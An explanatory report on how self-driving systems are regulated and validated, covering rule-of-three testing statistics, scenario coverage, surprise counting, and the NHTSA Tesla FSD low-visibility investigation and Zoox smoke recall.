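The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the United States voted for the global text under the 1998 agreement, but the vote did not make it American law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of such a text, and can give written notice if it cannot. American makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards,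 which officials wrote mostly with human drivers in mind. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of these standards apply to vehicles such as driverless ones.

On 31 July 2026 the agency invited comments on planned guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, system capabilities and data monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs lists the comment period as ending in July 2027. The guidance would not bind manufacturers, and neither this notice nor the one on the global text requires a vehicle to detect the limits of its operational design domain or to stop when it passes them. The agency can still demand a recall if it finds a safety defect.

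### How much failure-free driving proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time it meets a condition. The probability of no failure in *n* independent encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this equal to 0.05, so

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and therefore *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a self-driving taxi brakes correctly for a pedestrian in 300 out of 300 staged encounters with low sun on a wet road, its failure rate in such encounters could still be 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

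The encounters must also be independent. If failures cluster in consecutive frames, thousands of frames from 20 drives into the sun count as little more than 20 encounters, and the upper limit is about 14%.

The EU regulation suggests, as a rough guide, an acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation. By the rule of three, manufacturers would need 30 million hours without a death to support that figure. A fleet of 1,500 taxis, each driving 16 hours a day, would take about three and a half years to drive that many hours. A fleet that just met the criterion would have a 5% chance of completing those hours without a death, and one ten times safer would have a 74% chance. The regulation also lets manufacturers use other measures and methods.

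Even this record would prove little about a rare condition. If low sun on a wet road makes up 0.2% of driving, the 30 million hours contain 60,000 hours of it. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour on the death rate in that condition, 500 times the overall criterion.

For a condition that never occurred during testing, the rule can only put an upper bound on how common it is. A condition absent from 10,000 representative test drives could still occur on as many as 3 drives in 10,000. At that rate, a fleet making 30,000 trips a day would encounter it nine times a day, and the tests would not show how the taxis respond. Moving the fleet to another city weakens the bound, because the test drives no longer represent its trips.

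### Coverage, surprises and monitoring after release

Scenario coverage addresses the shortage of rare conditions by creating them on purpose. For example, a simulator can produce 30,000 encounters with low sun on a wet road. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* treats proof of safe behaviour in known scenarios as part of the foundation of ISO 21448, together with a sufficiently low chance of meeting unknown unsafe ones. Under the EU regulation, makers should also not limit the values they test to those in existing databases.

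Test coverage can only be measured against a list of conditions. Vassilev and colleagues' grid of six factors produced 972 scenarios, and adding four factors with three levels each would raise that to 78,732. A maker could test every one of these and still miss a factor that matters but is not on the list. The simulator may also reproduce a condition badly. Delegates considered a June 2026 amendment to the global text that would require makers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool.

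Surprise counting tries to estimate what the list leaves out. Test staff record every kind of condition that the engineers did not expect, and count the kinds they have seen exactly once. If there are many, more are probably still to come. The Good–Turing formula, a standard statistical tool, estimates the chance that the next drive will bring a new kind as

(number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of drives).

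If 12 kinds of condition each appeared exactly once in 10,000 drives, the estimated chance that the next drive meets a kind not yet seen is 0.12%. At 30,000 trips a day, about 36 trips daily would meet a condition absent from those 10,000 drives.

This method is attractive because it measures unknown conditions without waiting for crashes. Philip Koopman, who led the writing of UL 4600, has argued that it matters whether surprises come from a few common causes or many rare ones. Suppose 10,000 kinds of surprise remain and each occurs once in 10 million trips. Together they affect one trip in 1,000, and fixing 100 of them lowers that rate by only 1%.

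However, the estimate depends on how finely staff divide surprises into kinds. If they file every strange reflection under "glare", few kinds will appear only once and the estimate will fall, though the road is no safer. The estimate also counts many surprises that are harmless. More seriously, it counts only surprises that a person or system detects, and a monitor that cannot detect a corruption will not report it.

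Monitoring after release has the strongest support in the new rules, partly because only a large fleet can accumulate enough hours. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the regulation, says it does not compromise on safety. The AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, welcomes the rules as a beginning but warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. Delegates have requested a mandate for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

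The public faces unknown conditions before the maker has found them. Software updates add to the problem, because hours driven with the old version count as evidence for the new one only if the relevant behaviour has not changed. The EU regulation helps by requiring a record of the software version for each logged event.

The required event log is less helpful for failures that go unnoticed. The events a vehicle has to log include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, minimal risk manoeuvres and detected failures. If the camera model misses a pedestrian in the glare, the monitor raises no alarm and the pedestrian steps back in time, none of these events has occurred. For the events it does log, the vehicle has to record the date, time and position, from which an investigator could work out the height of the sun. But the required data do not include camera images or the state of the road. A manufacturer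 that wants to find unnoticed failures has to collect more data, for example by saving the camera images whenever the lidar detects a pedestrian that the camera model missed.

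## What do crashes and recalls show about warnings of poor visibility?

Crash and recall records show that cars on public roads have failed to recognise glare, fog, dust or smoke, or have reacted to them too late. The main case is a US investigation of Tesla covering about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The records do not show how often such failures happen, or whether these conditions were missing from the data used to fit the monitors.

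### From four crashes to nine

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) uses only cameras to drive the car while a human supervises. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's explanation that vision had become so good that radar only added noise. During this change Tesla developed a degradation detection system, a failure monitor meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver, who serves as the fallback.

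NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, opened its investigation on 17 October 2024. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, and the alleged defect was that FSD's controls did not react appropriately to poor visibility.

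By 18 March 2026, the agency had found nine crashes and extended the investigation to an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It had also redefined the alleged defect as the monitor's failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately". It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step that *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes as necessary before the agency can seek a recall.

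NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing document of the earlier phase, reports that in the crashes investigators reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of this kind. In each of them, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the perception model and its monitor had failed together.

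### Would Tesla's update have helped?

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to the agency seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

"Affected" is a weaker claim than "prevented", since an earlier alert helps only if the driver has time to act on it. Even if the update had prevented all three crashes, six would remain. Nine cases are also too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample of such crashes, the share the update might affect could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

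The nine crashes are not a random sample, and some of them may have influenced the update. NHTSA mentions updates that Tesla made in response to known crashes in the investigation. Testing a monitor on crashes that prompted its redesign is like testing it on the data it was fitted on, so three in nine may be too favourable an estimate for new crashes. The agency is concerned about the updated system as well as the original. In March 2026 it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

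In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla also presented a change to its cameras' processing, "direct photon-counting", as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Reading the sensor more directly might well help when bright light washes out the processed image. It is less likely to solve the problem of fog or dust, which removes contrast before the light reaches the camera.

### What the regulator asked Tesla

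On 2 July 2026, the agency sent Tesla a 24-part list of questions, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several of them ask for the quantities needed to evaluate a failure monitor:

| Information requested | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Time from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it | Detection delay |
| Time from recognition to the driver's alert | Further loss of warning time |
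| Time from the alert to disengagement | How long the driver has before FSD hands over control |
| Conditions that the system cannot recognise | Conditions in which it misses every failure, unless another cue raises an alarm |
| Time from the last visibility alert to each crash | Warning time the driver actually had |
| Correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences | Miss rate and false-alarm rate |
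| Number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training, validation and test data | Whether these conditions were unseen |

The delays matter because an alarm can count as a detection and still come too late to prevent a crash. Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a dust cloud comes into view, with a stopped car hidden 150 metres ahead. The system takes two seconds to recognise the dust and another second to alert the driver, which leaves 60 metres. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, so braking starts 15 metres from the stopped car. Braking at 6 m/s², the Tesla still hits the car at about 97 km/h.

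This driver would need 120 metres to stop, so the alert would have to come within one second of the dust appearing. A miss rate that counts any alarm before impact would record a success here. A more useful miss rate would count a failure as missed unless the alarm came early enough for the driver to avoid the crash.

NHTSA asks Tesla for error counts but does not specify whether a "true positive" is a degraded image or an image that FSD misread. The same monitor can get very different results under these two definitions. NHTSA also does not ask Tesla to separate the counts for fog, glare and dust. If dust is rare in the test data, the overall miss rate could be low even if the miss rate in dust is high.

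The agency also asks which updates since April 2023 were meant to reduce false alarms, meaning unnecessary braking or slowing in poor visibility, and whether they changed the number of misses. It is not publicly known whether Tesla raised an alarm threshold to do this, but the question shows that investigators consider it possible. They also ask whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds after introducing photon counting, which could have shifted the monitor's scores.

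An alert also has to get the driver's attention. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and the agency asks why. The change would not affect the monitor's measured miss rate, but a driver looking out of the window could easily overlook a silent yellow message. If the monitor warned in time of 90% of failures and drivers noticed 70% of the warnings, drivers would notice a timely warning for only 63% of failures.

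Drivers may be less watchful if they overestimate the system. The letter quotes a post in which Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to someone who said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. The agency asks Tesla whether this and 14 other public statements match what FSD can do. It notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known visibility had become too poor for FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

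Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. The agency can fine a company up to $27,874 per violation per day for not responding fully, but it allows extensions and confidential replies. No public reply, recall or closure of the case seems to have followed by late November. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash in mid-October, still described the engineering analysis as under way. When the agency upgraded the investigation in March, Transport Topics reported that Tesla had not immediately responded to Bloomberg's request for comment.

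### The Zoox smoke recall

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its software after a single incident in which no one was injured. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle came upon a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke. Emergency crews had not yet put out cones. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed out with guidance from a remote worker.

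The recall covered all 105 Zoox robotaxis on public roads. The company described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. When it made its first filing on 8 July, it had no software fix ready and relied on stronger measures to keep its vehicles away from active fires. It released new software on 15 July, 25 days after the incident.

Keeping robotaxis away from fires is a reasonable temporary restriction that works even if the vehicle cannot recognise smoke. But it requires someone to know where the fire is, and a robotaxi may arrive before anyone has reported it.

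The hard braking shows that the vehicle reacted to something, but only after entering the scene. With no driver on board, a warning would have been useless unless the software had also slowed or stopped the vehicle, or called for remote help, before that point.

It is unclear whether smoke was a new condition for the software. The filing describes an update that "enhances existing capability" to detect heavy smoke. But in a statement reported in Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*, the company described the update as "adding the ability to detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations", and the existing capability it mentioned was detecting emergency scenes. The filing does not settle the question because its field for the cause of the defect is blank.

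The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA had written to self-driving companies about several robotaxis that drove into active emergency scenes. If some of them did so in clear air, better smoke detection would deal with only part of the danger.

Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records, but the filing does not give the number of times its vehicles had encountered heavy smoke. The one failure would suggest a serious gap if it happened in the only encounter, but a much rarer problem if there had been 500.

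In another recent case, Waymo recalled thousands of robotaxis after some drove through construction zones at speed, according to Transport Topics. The vehicles failed to handle an unusual road layout, and nothing in the account suggests that weather or a degraded sensor was the cause.

### Why crashes do not give a miss rate

Investigators mainly examine cases where something went wrong, so their records contain few of a monitor's successes. Suppose FSD's perception fails 10,000 times in poor visibility. The monitor warns the driver in time in 9,900 cases, and the driver always takes over. In the other 100, the driver notices the danger unaided 90 times and the car crashes 10 times. None of the 10 crashes would have had a timely warning, even though the monitor missed only 1% of the failures.

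The nine Tesla crashes are good evidence that the monitor can fail in ordinary glare, fog and dust, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails. They also don't show how often it gives false alarms, because needless alerts rarely lead to crash reports.

Calculating a crash rate for fog would also require the distance that cars had driven in fog with FSD engaged, and that figure is missing. In its July letter, NHTSA requests monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility. Tesla's published safety figures, as summarised in Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), are also overall averages. They show roughly 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features.

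An average like that can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 1% of FSD's miles are in poor visibility, and its collision rate there is 20 times its rate elsewhere. The overall figure could still be 5.4 million miles per collision, while the figure for poor visibility would be about 320,000. Human drivers also crash more often in fog, so a fair comparison would use their rate in the same conditions.

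The number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes in which FSD was engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA learned of two of the nine crashes from Tesla and seven from mandatory crash reports or the media, but none from owners' complaints. Investigators planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

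The definition of a relevant crash also leaves out some crashes in poor visibility. The July letter covers conditions that the car cannot clear, and notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may overcome darkness. FSD must also have been engaged at some point between 15 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. If thick fog made a driver take over from FSD 20 seconds before a crash, that crash would not be counted, even if the monitor had given no warning.

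People outside the agency may find even a reported crash hard to interpret. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn. After a Tesla hit a parked police car in California in October 2026, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part.

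Software changes make old crashes a less reliable guide to current cars. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to early users on 21 November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) lists a new vision network and better speed handling in bad weather among the changes. The new version may be safer in fog, but the nine crashes can't show whether it is.

The public also does not know what data Tesla or Zoox used to fit their monitors. In its letter, NHTSA names two versions of Tesla's system, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker, and asks for the size of their datasets and ten random training examples of each condition that triggers them. A failure in airborne dust, for example, would be a failure on an unseen corruption if the training data contained no dust. If the data contained thousands of dusty images, the cause might instead be a high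 threshold, slow processing or a camera image with too little information.
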